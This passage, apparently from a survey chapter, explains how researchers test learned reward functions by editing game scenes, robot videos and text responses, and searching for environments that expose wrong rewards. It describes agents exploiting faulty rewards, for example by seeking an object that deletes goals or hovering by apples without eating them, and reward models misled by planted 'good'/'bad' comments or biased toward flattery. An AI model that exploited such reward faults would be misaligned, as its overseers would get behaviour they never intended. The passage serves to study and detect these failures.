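| Remove the goal | 0 | About 1 |
| Add a second goal as the agent reaches the first | 1 | About 0 |
| Add many goals as the agent reaches one | 1 | Strongly negative |

The first two results fit the guess. The third requires a small correction to it, because the simple rule would have given 0. The network apparently lowers the score further when more goals are visible.

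The saliency map had shown which image mattered, but not what the network did with it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers often overlook this difference. Of the 46 saliency-based claims they collected about game-playing agents, only three came with further experimental evidence. In Breakout, for example, where a ball knocks out bricks, a gap in the wall lights up on the saliency map, which is often taken to mean that agents learn to aim at it. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the bright area did not reliably move with the gap. They recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them.

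### Why the wrong reward still trained a good agent

Michaud and colleagues then created a world with goals in both corners. The learned reward gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative values everywhere else, whereas the true reward gave 1 and 0. Yet new policies trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward.

This is because an agent learns from the difference between its options. Reaching one of the two goals hides it, so that move still scores higher than the others. Suppose the learned reward is −0.1 for each step that ends away from a goal and 0 for a step that ends on one. An agent that reaches a goal on its fifth step totals −0.4, while one that wanders for 50 steps totals −5, so the best policy is still to go straight to a goal.

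Michaud and colleagues also imagined a world in which the same reward would fail completely, because it contains an object that deletes all the goals when the agent touches it. The learned reward is about 1 when no goal is in view, so the agent would learn to go to this object, and its true return would be 0.

Removing the goal by hand had already exposed this fault. But adding a second goal had produced an equally large error that turned out to be harmless. A tester could score a good move and a bad move in the same edited scene and check that the good one still scores higher, instead of looking at the size of the error. Michaud and colleagues suggest that measures like EPIC could be a starting point for better tools.

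### The score display in two Atari games

Michaud and colleagues repeated the study with two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, again training the reward networks on exact labels. They blurred each part of the screen in turn and measured how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, the reward depended mostly on the position of the ball, which makes sense because players score when the ball hits bricks. In Seaquest, it depended mostly on the score display.

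The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates it at the same step as the reward, so the network only has to detect that some pixels have changed. Breakout updates it one step later, too late for the network to use it in predicting that reward.

The researchers then removed the display without retraining the reward networks. The Breakout reward's output stayed the same, while the Seaquest reward's became much noisier. A tester might therefore expect performance to drop more in Seaquest. Michaud and colleagues trained policies in all four conditions and measured their true returns. The last column divides the return from the learned reward by the return from the true reward.

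| Game | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The ratio fell slightly in Breakout and rose in Seaquest, the opposite of what would be expected from the outputs. The edit correctly predicted which reward's scores would change, but not which agents would do worse. The Breakout reward also led to poor results with the score shown, so a sensible saliency map does not guarantee a good reward.

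These are single figures without error bars, so part of the pattern may be chance. The policies may also have been using the displayed score themselves. Hiding it reduced the return of Seaquest policies trained on the true reward by 47%, although the true reward does not depend on the display. Similarly, when Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, trained agents did worse. Removing the display from the game changes the input to both the reward and the policy. To isolate the effect on the reward, an experimenter could hide the score from the reward network but leave it visible to the policy.

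### Designing an edit

A useful edit starts with a claim that the result could prove wrong. For example, two screens can test the claim that the reward rises when the score display changes, even if the player has not scored. The claim that the reward responds to the score is too vague to test this way.

The edit should change only the feature the claim is about. Atrey and colleagues advise changing the state of the game and letting the game render the new image. Blurring or painting over pixels can produce an image that the game would never render, and the network's response to it may be meaningless. They also warn against "fat-hand" edits, which accidentally change something else that matters. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

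The tester should decide on the right answer before looking at the scores, but this can be hard. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went to the gem. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about the shape or the colour, and the training task had not settled that.

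Finally, the edited scene has to be one that the reward can sensibly score, which can conflict with changing one thing at a time. In the gridworld tasks by Chen and colleagues, a glass of water ripples only while the agent moves. A tester who suspects that the reward depends on calm water might want to calm the water while the agent keeps moving, but that scene can't happen in these tasks. The tester could instead let the agent stand still away from the goal, but then both the water and the movement have changed.

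Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, avoided impossible scenes by comparing two short runs in which the agent starts from the same state but takes different actions. Both runs come from the environment, so every state in them is reachable. They generated these pairs automatically for a learned reward in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. They favoured pairs in which the two runs were similar but received different rewards. To measure how informative the pairs were, they trained a neural network on 800 of them, as a stand-in for a human, and tested how well it predicted the reward for unseen runs. Its predictions correlated with the real values at about 0.6 at most. They did not test whether people could learn from the pairs.

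However, a test restricted to reachable states can miss serious faults. In the original gridworld, the goal vanished only when the agent was standing on it, so Wehner and colleagues' method could not have produced the scene with the goal removed, which exposed the most serious fault. That scene was still a fair test, because people know the correct score for it and a later environment might contain it. A scene of random pixels would meet neither condition.

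### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Researchers also edit environments to test trained policies, but they can't tell from a policy's mistakes alone whether its reward was wrong. When experimenters moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They could blame the policy only because they knew the game's own reward was correct.

Even the policy's fault is easy to misjudge, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained with the coin always at the end collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. When the trained agent missed the coin, it ran straight past. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result, but found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere.

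A tester could check a learned reward in this game by comparing its output at the end of a level with and without the coin. Langosco and colleagues did something similar with the agent's critic, which predicts future reward and guides the policy during training, using 950 images from different stages of the levels. The critic's values were much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of the coin made no significant difference.

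The policy had learned something different from the critic. In another edit, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest values just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Testers therefore can't use one network's behaviour to infer what another has learned, even when the two were trained together.

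Recent robotics benchmarks make similar edits. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports that success collapsed across robot models when a distracting object stood where the target usually stands. The robots more often touched only the distractor in this test than in tests with distractors based on colour or shape, where they more often still went for the target. This is strong evidence that the policies rely on position, but it does not test a learned reward.

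### Robot rewards that use camera images

Many newer robot rewards score camera images or video, so testers can edit the colours, the lighting or the viewpoint. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* describes a test in which a simulated robot should handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube had the same colour throughout each task. The researchers then swapped the colours and counted how many pairs of runs an ordinary preference-trained reward ranked correctly.

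| Task | Original colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 5.3% |

Random guessing would give about 50%, so the 5.3% for pulling shows that the reward systematically preferred the wrong cube. Accuracy on pairs with the original colours did not reveal this. When the researchers trained one reward on all four tasks and added reasons such as "the cube is larger", at least 96% of its rankings were correct after the swap.

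Other studies make edits that should leave the reward unchanged. *RARM* (2026) took video of one successful robot run and added glare, a green tint or a black box, or tilted the viewpoint. The reward model's estimate of progress still rose almost steadily each time. But a program that counted frames would also pass this test, so a tester also needs edits that should change the score.

In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) shuffled nearby frames of a successful run, which disrupts the task and should lower the reward, and moved the camera, which doesn't affect the task and should leave the reward unchanged. They compared their own reward, DiTaR, with three others on simulated tasks, and also trained agents on each reward.

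| Reward | Change after shuffling | Size of change after moving camera | Success of trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiTaR | −22.2% | 24.3% | 94.3% |
| VIPER | −10.2% | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| Diffusion Reward | −0.6% | 42.8% | 13.1% |
| ReWiND | +0.1% | 59.5% | 65.2% |

DiTaR did best on both tests, but moving the camera still changed its score about as much as scrambling the task did. ReWiND did worst on both, yet its agents succeeded more often than those trained on VIPER or Diffusion Reward. The agents also received the task's own reward, and training on that reward alone gave 56.8% success. As in the Atari games, results on the edited environments did not reliably predict which agents would do well.

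People can use the same kind of edit to teach a reward. When someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, they also change the arm's posture, path and distance from everything else on the table. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) keep the robot's motion fixed and move the laptop instead, so that only the laptop can explain the correction. In a scene with a cup beside the laptop, none of their models learned that only the laptop mattered when the corrections changed the robot's motion. One model learned this when they moved the laptop, while two others learned to avoid too large an area. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it's not yet clear how well this works with ordinary users.

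### From changed scores to changed behaviour

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a way to use a reward's scores to predict how training will change a robot's behaviour. They studied Robometer, a reward model that scores robot videos against a written instruction. In their main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but it sometimes opened the upper one instead.

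Robometer gave an average score of 0.64 to successful runs and 0.61 to runs that opened the wrong drawer. The average for all runs was 0.32, because most failures made little progress. When the researchers changed the instruction to ask for the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. This showed that it responded to the kind of task but not to which drawer the instruction named.

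The reward therefore ranked success above failure correctly on average, but training on it could still cause harm. Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the initial probability of each run by exp(r/β), where r is the run's score and β is the penalty's strength, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. When the penalty is strong, a type of run becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the runs it competes with.

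In the drawer task, for example, 17.2% of runs succeeded at the start and 14.1% opened the wrong drawer. If β = 1 and every run gets the average score for its type, successful runs rise to about 23% and wrong-drawer runs to about 18%, while the share of runs in which the robot achieved little falls.

To fix the reward, Luo and colleagues edited the scene after each run. They put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place, rendered the images again and scored them with the same reward model. The average score of wrong-drawer runs fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. In the same calculation, success rises to about 24% and wrong-drawer runs fall to about 13%. In actual training, success also rose, but wrong-drawer runs stayed roughly level.

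| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Robometer with edited images | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help, so the edit itself made the difference. Results were similar on a real robot, where policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.8% for those trained with edited images. Their success rates were almost equal.

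Luo and colleagues applied their rule to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward, and it correctly predicted each time whether wrong-object runs would become more common than under the true reward. They made seven of the predictions before training. The rule needs between 120 and 512 runs of the starting policy, compared with 5,040 runs for training once, but someone has to label which runs used the wrong object. They have tested it on two simulated tasks so far, and it finds only mistakes that the starting policy already makes and that the tester has thought to label.

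## Searching automatically for environments that expose a wrong reward

A hand-made edit to an environment tests for a fault that someone already suspects. A program can search more widely by generating many environments and selecting those in which the learned reward is most likely to fail. Without a reference reward, the program cannot measure failure directly. Several methods instead keep a range of rewards that all fit the evidence so far and look for environments in which these rewards favour different behaviour. The rewards cannot all be right in such an environment, and a person can judge which behaviour is better.

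### Inverse reward design and the lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for these terrains, and it works on the maps she has in mind. But she never thought of lava, so her reward doesn't penalize it, and the robot may drive straight through lava if a map contains it.

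The researchers treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If w* is the true reward and w̃ is the one she writes, then

P(w̃ given w*) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training),

where β describes how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. Alice's training maps have no lava, so a reward that penalises lava leads to the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. Her choice therefore provides no evidence about lava, and every possible value for it remains as likely as before.

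Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the total reward. The robot can reach the target in four steps, one of them over lava, or in eight steps over dirt. Three possible rewards fit Alice's maps equally well and differ only in the amount they add for a step on lava.

| Added for lava | Return of short route | Return of detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −24 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +20 | 16 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
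| Worst case | −24 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average return will cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case, which favours the detour. They acknowledge that this caution would also keep the robot away from something good, such as a pot of gold. If the true value were +20, the detour would lose 24.

The worst case also depends on each reward's zero point, which the evidence does not determine. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers got the best results by shifting each reward so that typical behaviour on the training maps scored zero.

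The experiments tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors whose readings agreed for every terrain in training but not for lava, which one sensor registered as grass and the other as the target. A reward based on either sensor fitted the training maps, so this version tested whether the robot would rely on a spurious feature. A robot that took the stated reward literally could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified. The method also helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements and no indicator for lava. It did less well when the stated reward was based on a terrain classifier's labels, because the program then had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned from those labels, and estimate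 how uncertain that sum was.

The robot does not learn whether lava is bad by avoiding it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the next step to be using the robot's remaining uncertainty to choose questions for the designer.

### Choosing the most informative environment

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built such a procedure:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in some starting environments.
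2. The program infers a distribution over possible true rewards and represents it with 500 samples.
3. It draws 64 candidate environments at random and plans the best behaviour for each sampled reward in each environment.
4. It selects the environment in which the designer's answer should reduce the uncertainty most.
5. The designer writes a reward that works in the new environment, either alone or together with all the earlier ones. The program updates the distribution and returns to step 3.

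The information gain is how much the designer's answer reduces uncertainty about which reward is right. When two rewards are equally likely, the gain is one bit if they lead to different routes in an environment and the answer identifies the right reward. If they lead to the same route, the gain is zero.

The program tends to find environments where the current reward fails, although it does not search for the one where that reward does worst. This happens because when plausible rewards favour different behaviour, the current best guess at the reward has a good chance of being wrong.

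He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road, with two other cars and two traffic cones in the way. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, including speed, control effort and closeness to other cars. They varied the starting positions to create about 274,000 environments for development and 91,000 for deployment.

With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret in the deployment environments than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded roads. The environments it selected also exposed more of the current reward's regret. Some of them looked easy, such as a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

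The researchers then had 14 robotics experts from their own institution design rewards over four rounds. They counted seven kinds of bad driving, such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road, and found the fewest instances with rewards designed using the informative environments. In some environments that the experts rated as clear failures, such as those where the car narrowly missed another, it did none of these seven things, so a search for them alone would have overlooked those failures.

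He and Dragan have no proof that the method will find edge cases. It also needs many realistic environments, and if the robot is deployed in one drastically different from these, it may still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

Planning also takes a lot of computation. With 500 rewards and 64 environments, each proposal requires 32,000 plans. The researchers could compute about 158 plans per second in large batches, and a proposal took four minutes. Computing the plans one at a time, at about 2.6 per second, would take around three and a half hours. These plans covered only ten time steps of a simple car model. The method would be intractable if each plan required reinforcement learning, and He and Dragan leave that problem open.

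### Choosing the environment and the comparison together

In He and Dragan's method, designers had to write a reward in every round, which most people could not do. Choosing the better of two runs is easier. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) searches for an environment and a pair of runs to compare at the same time.

Their program also keeps a distribution over the weights of a reward's features. For each environment, it samples several very different sets of weights, computes a good run for each set, and finds the pair of runs for which a person's choice would be most informative. An outer search uses the results from earlier environments to select the next one to try. For a delivery robot, the search might change a stretch of road from grass to gravel, so that the person has to choose between a shorter gravel route and a longer paved one.

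Tung and colleagues ran simulations in three domains with ten simulated users. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the learned reward and the user's true reward across a grid of feature values.

| Task | What the search changes | Final correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | Strength of the wind | 0.998 |
| Carrying coffee across a table | Positions of objects | 0.979 |
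| Delivering food | Road surfaces | 0.906 |

A method that used runs from a single environment, based on the current average estimate, levelled off at around 0.6. CRED did better than three methods that drew the same number of environments at random, with one exception. In the delivery task, random runs in random environments were competitive, probably because they did not have to reach the destination and so covered a wider range of features.

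That advantage did not hold for real people, who found such runs harder to judge. In a study, 25 participants each answered six questions per task with each method. The figures are medians.

| | CRED | Random environments | One fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

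The differences in correlation between CRED and the other two methods were all statistically significant, except against random environments in the coffee task. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so that the researchers would know the correct reward. The study therefore shows how efficiently people can convey an assigned preference, but not how consistently they would judge these scenes by their own preferences.

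CRED is a method for learning a reward, but a tester could also use the pairs it selects to examine a finished one. The tester would ask people which option in each pair they prefer and check whether the learned reward ranks the two the same way. These pairs should be a harder test than ordinary held-out comparisons, which resemble the training data.

### Labelling behaviour that has not happened

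The methods above describe the reward with a short list of features. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, apply a similar idea to rewards that are neural networks. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of the environment from recorded runs. It then uses the model to construct runs that nobody has carried out, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The program constructs four kinds of run:

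- runs with the highest predicted reward
- runs with the lowest predicted reward
- runs on which several copies of the reward network disagree most
- runs that are least like those already labelled.

Runs with the highest predicted reward are the most direct test of the learned reward. If the user labels one neutral or unsafe, the reward has a fault that an agent could exploit.

One such fault appeared in a task where a point has to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. In the initial demonstrations, the point moved up and to the right to the goal. The learned reward extrapolated this pattern and gave high scores to positions beyond the goal. The first runs constructed for high reward therefore ended in the far corner, which exposed the fault before any agent acted on the reward. After the simulated user labelled these runs neutral, later runs gathered inside the goal.

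The final reward classified every unsafe state correctly, and the agent using it never entered the trap. Two comparison methods used labels only from runs in the training environment, where the point started far from the trap. Their rewards identified no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time when the point started in the opposite corner.

Searching for high scores addresses a weakness of reward distances, which miss errors outside their coverage. It can also catch errors that a search for disagreement misses. If every copy of the network has learned to reward the brake light, the copies will agree, but a run full of brake lights will still get a high score, and a person can reject it. However, Reddy and colleagues found that leaving out the high-reward runs did not hurt performance in the trap task, so the other kinds of run could make up for them. In a car-racing game, the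 low-reward runs mattered most because they supplied examples of leaving the road.

A constructed run also has to make sense to the person who labels it. ReQueST therefore maximises

usefulness of the run + λ × log(probability of the run under the learned model).

When λ is 0, the program can construct impossible runs, and when λ is large it keeps to realistic ones. The trap task required λ = 0, because Reddy and colleagues had designed it so that realistic runs from the training start rarely reached the trap. Car racing worked best when every run was feasible under the model, and recognising handwritten digits worked best with a value in between. A tester therefore needs some idea of how much deployment will differ from training in order to choose λ.

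Reddy and colleagues used only simulated users. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried the method with real people in a three-dimensional arena, where an agent had to eat apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model. One contractor then spent eight hours drawing reward curves for 500 clips of random behaviour, and another two hours drawing curves for 200 clips constructed to have very high or very low predicted reward.

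The agent ate two of the three apples on average, and the whole process had 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of those falls were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The second round of labels took only a small share of the human time, so checking the highest-scoring behaviour can take little extra work once a good model of the environment exists.

The same experiment shows a fault that this kind of search cannot expose. The researchers had told contractors to draw a higher reward the closer the agent was to an apple, so the best policy under that reward was to walk up to an apple and stand there without eating it. A contractor who followed the instructions would have approved of such a run. Rahtz and colleagues foresaw the problem and programmed a bonus of 100 for moments when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, which usually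 meant that the agent had eaten the apple.

### Searching for contrasting paths

Wehner and colleagues also use a search to find the pairs of runs with which they explain a reward, but they leave the environment unchanged. Their program generates alternatives to a recorded run and scores each pair on six criteria. The two runs should be similar, receive very different rewards, be short, start at a moment when the choice of action matters, and differ from pairs the user has already seen. The alternative should also be something an agent trained on the reward could plausibly do.

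The researchers compared two ways of generating the alternative. The simpler one departs from the recorded run three times and then follows the trained policy, with a 55% chance of stopping at each step. The other is a tree search, which tries many sequences of actions, simulates how each might continue and explores the promising ones further. Both methods start from every step of the recorded run and keep the best pair.

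The tree search took about 15 seconds per pair, compared with about 5 for the simpler method. The neural network that stood in for a human predicted the learned reward best after training on pairs from the tree search, and much worse after training on random pairs. Of the six criteria, a large difference in reward was most strongly linked to better predictions.

Even with the best pairs, the network's predictions were far from perfect. Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons, including too few examples and a learned reward that often gave different values to similar-looking situations. Such inconsistency would be worth a tester's investigation. Better predictions would show that the pairs reveal more about the learned reward, but a person would still have to notice that the reward is wrong. The method also requires a policy already trained on the reward and an environment that the program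 can reset to an earlier state.

### How few questions can certify a reward

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) ask in *Value Alignment Verification* how many well-chosen questions it would take to establish that an agent's reward is right. They compare this to a driving test, a short exam that works for any candidate.

Their proofs assume that the agent maximises some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester also uses. If Φ(A) is the discounted total of each feature along run A, then an agent with weights w prefers run A to run B when

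w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0.

Each correct answer rules out all the weights under which that answer would be wrong. The test is complete when all remaining weights would lead only to behaviour that is also optimal for the tester. Many possible questions rule out nothing new, so the program can drop them.

In one example, an agent on an island gets 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each land cell and −50 for each water cell. Suppose route A crosses two more land cells than route B and one fewer water cell. Ignoring discounting, an agent that prefers A must have 2 × (land weight) − (water weight) > 0. The tester's weights give −2 + 50 = 48. Brown and colleagues showed that two such questions are enough to certify any agent on this island. The first checks that the agent would rather reach the goal than keep walking on land, and the second that it prefers land to water.

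They also tested the method in a driving simulation, where the tester knows the right reward only through preferences between runs. With 100 answers from a simulated human, the program produced a six-question test that classified every reward in the evaluation correctly. In a pilot study with answers from real people, accuracy was 72%.

They also prove that a tester can use two questions to certify an agent in infinitely many environments that share the same states and reward. But for each question, the tester must be free to construct any environment and must read the agent's entire optimal policy there, which is far more demanding than comparing two runs.

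A learned reward easily satisfies the first assumption, because the tester can add up the reward along each run and the totals always give a consistent ranking. The assumption about shared features is much harder to justify. Suppose a learned reward for the island has the correct three weights but also gives 60 for any cell with a flag. If neither question includes a flag, the reward will pass the test. If a flag later appears in the water, that cell will be worth −50 + 60 = 10, and the agent will have a reason to go in.

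### Faults outside the search

The other searches have similar limits. In the spacecraft task, CRED could change only the wind, so it could not have exposed a reward that depended on the colour of the landing pad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if their maps described terrain by its colour values, probably none of the weighted sums they considered would come close to the true reward. The method from He and Dragan lets the designer add a feature later and recalculates the distribution from all the earlier answers, but the designer still has to notice from the car's behaviour that a feature is missing.

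People must also be able to judge the behaviour they see. Reddy and colleagues doubt that users could do this for long, complex tasks, such as managing a public transport system or planning a series of drug treatments. A search that measures regret automatically, as in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, avoids human judgement but needs a correct reward. If it used the learned reward instead, it could find environments where the policy earns less of that reward than it could, but not environments where the reward itself is wrong.

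The search may also find a severe failure in an environment that will never exist. He and Dragan's generator, for example, sometimes produced scenes in which other cars ran into obstacles. A tester could rank environments by regret multiplied by their probability, so that a regret of 100 with a probability of one in a million would count for less than a regret of 1 with a probability of one in a thousand. This works only if the probabilities describe the place where the agent will be used. If Alice had estimated them from her training maps, she would have given lava a probability of zero, and the search would have discarded the environment she needed to see.

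## Rewriting texts to test language reward models

A language reward model gives a score R(x, y) to a prompt x and a response y. The prompt serves as the environment, because it sets the situation in which the language model acts, and the response serves as the action. To test the reward model, researchers change words instead of moving a coin or a wall.

Text is easier to edit than a game in that the tester does not have to simulate anything. But when someone moves the coin in a game, the engine keeps the rest of the level in place, while a person or program that changes the tone of a response may also correct its spelling or drop a fact.

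### Edits that should and should not change the ranking

As with the robot videos, testers need both meaning-preserving and quality-changing edits. A meaning-preserving edit changes the wording, spelling or layout of a response but not its quality, so a good reward model should rank responses as it did before. A quality-changing edit, such as replacing a correct fact with a false one, should change the ranking.

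An edit that preserves a response's meaning can still justify a different score. For example, wrapping a response in quotation marks makes its style worse. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) therefore edits both responses in a pair in the same way and checks only whether the better one still scores higher. In one example, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. "Dolphin and shark" is better than a sentence that names three kinds of animal, and it should still score higher when both responses have extra spaces around the punctuation.

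### Twenty-eight edits and ten reward models

Wu and colleagues took their pairs from RewardBench and edited them in 28 ways. Some edits follow fixed templates, such as adding ten quotation marks at each end of a text or appending a meaningless phrase. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typing errors, a paraphrase by a language model, or five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. A few apply to only one subject. For example, one renames the variables in a program and removes unnecessary spaces, which makes the program harder to read but doesn't change what it does.

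The researchers tested ten leading reward models. Seven give each response a score, and three are language models that read both responses and choose one. All ten became less accurate after the edits, and in many cases they did worse than random guessing. The largest drops mostly came from edits designed to mislead, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program and "good" to every line of a wrong one, but ordinary noise also caused large drops. Larger reward models were about as fragile as smaller ones. The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

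In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct response always shows its final answer in a box, and the wrong response always puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the solutions unchanged, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case.

A reward model that relied only on the box would have scored 100% before the swap and 0% afterwards. The fall to 73% means that the format change turned at least 22 of every 100 rankings from right to wrong. The model ranked most of the other pairs correctly in both formats, so it did not rely on the box alone.

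The swap also exposed a cue in the benchmark that more pairs of the same kind would not have revealed. As long as the box always accompanies the correct answer, a reward model can score highly either by checking the mathematics or by just favouring boxes. This is the same as the brake-light problem, except that the cue is in the test data.

### Training for consistency

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. For each response y with a score s in the training data, and a paraphrase ỹ, training minimises

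(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))².

The first term fits the score and the second penalises inconsistency. The researchers usually set α to 10. If the correct score is 4, and the model gives 4 to the response and 3 to its paraphrase, the first term is 0 and the second is 10.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

| Part of benchmark | Ordinary training, original pairs | Ordinary training, edited pairs | Consistency training, original pairs | Consistency training, edited pairs |
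|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Consistency training lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category. Some of that loss may be harmless, because a model that stops relying on cues like the box loses points on a benchmark that contains them. On edited pairs, accuracy rose in every category except safety, which the training data did not explicitly cover. The model had never trained on edits other than paraphrases, but in chat the average drop in accuracy from those edits still fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points.

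To test whether this helps in practice, the researchers had a language model write 64 responses to each prompt and used a reward model to pick one. The responses picked by the consistent reward model beat those picked by the ordinary one in up to 59% of cases. However, the judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases for training, so its preferences may have influenced both the training data and the verdict. People did not check the result.

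### Rewrites that change too much

Swapping answer formats was a precise edit, but many suspected biases involve broader qualities, such as length or tone. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses in a dataset doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long responses may also be more accurate.

Asking a language model to rewrite each response avoids some of this confusion but causes a different kind when the model also makes changes it wasn't asked to make. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observed in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when instructed to change only one other quality. If the reward model penalizes typos, the corrected text will score higher whether or not the quality being tested affects the score.

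Their method compares two texts that have both been through the rewriter. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of response y that has the attribute under test, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. If the original response has the attribute, the estimated effect is

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)).

The rewriter first removes the attribute and then puts it back. If the original lacks the attribute, the order is reversed and the estimate is

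R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The average over all responses is the attribute's effect on the reward. Reber and colleagues tested this using whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that should have no effect. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. In one example, errors affected 30% of the words.

| Version of the review | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
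|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly suggests that an opening vowel lowers the reward. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. As the researchers added more errors, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

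The proof that RATE works assumes, first, that the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute and, second, that the effect of those changes on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. Length could easily violate the first assumption. If the rewriter adds facts whenever it lengthens a response and drops them whenever it shortens one, the facts' effect on the score will not cancel, and RATE will count it as an effect of length.

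A tester can partly check the rewriter by comparing the scores of the original responses with those of the double rewrites. If the rewriter changed only the attribute, the two sets of scores would match. Reber and colleagues made this comparison for the tone of chat responses and found a clear shift in the scores.

RATE found much smaller effects of length in leading reward models than simple averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that poor measurement may account for most of the reported length bias. They also compared a popular reward model with another whose developers had tried to remove several of its biases, including length bias. The improvement was smaller than simple averages suggested, and the changes may have led the second model to penalise complexity.

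However, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found length bias in tests of five high-quality reward models. This is compatible with the earlier finding if length has a real effect that simple averages exaggerate. The study also still found biases towards overconfidence and towards telling users what they want to hear, as well as newer problems, including a preference for the style of particular language models.

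### Finding biases that nobody has named

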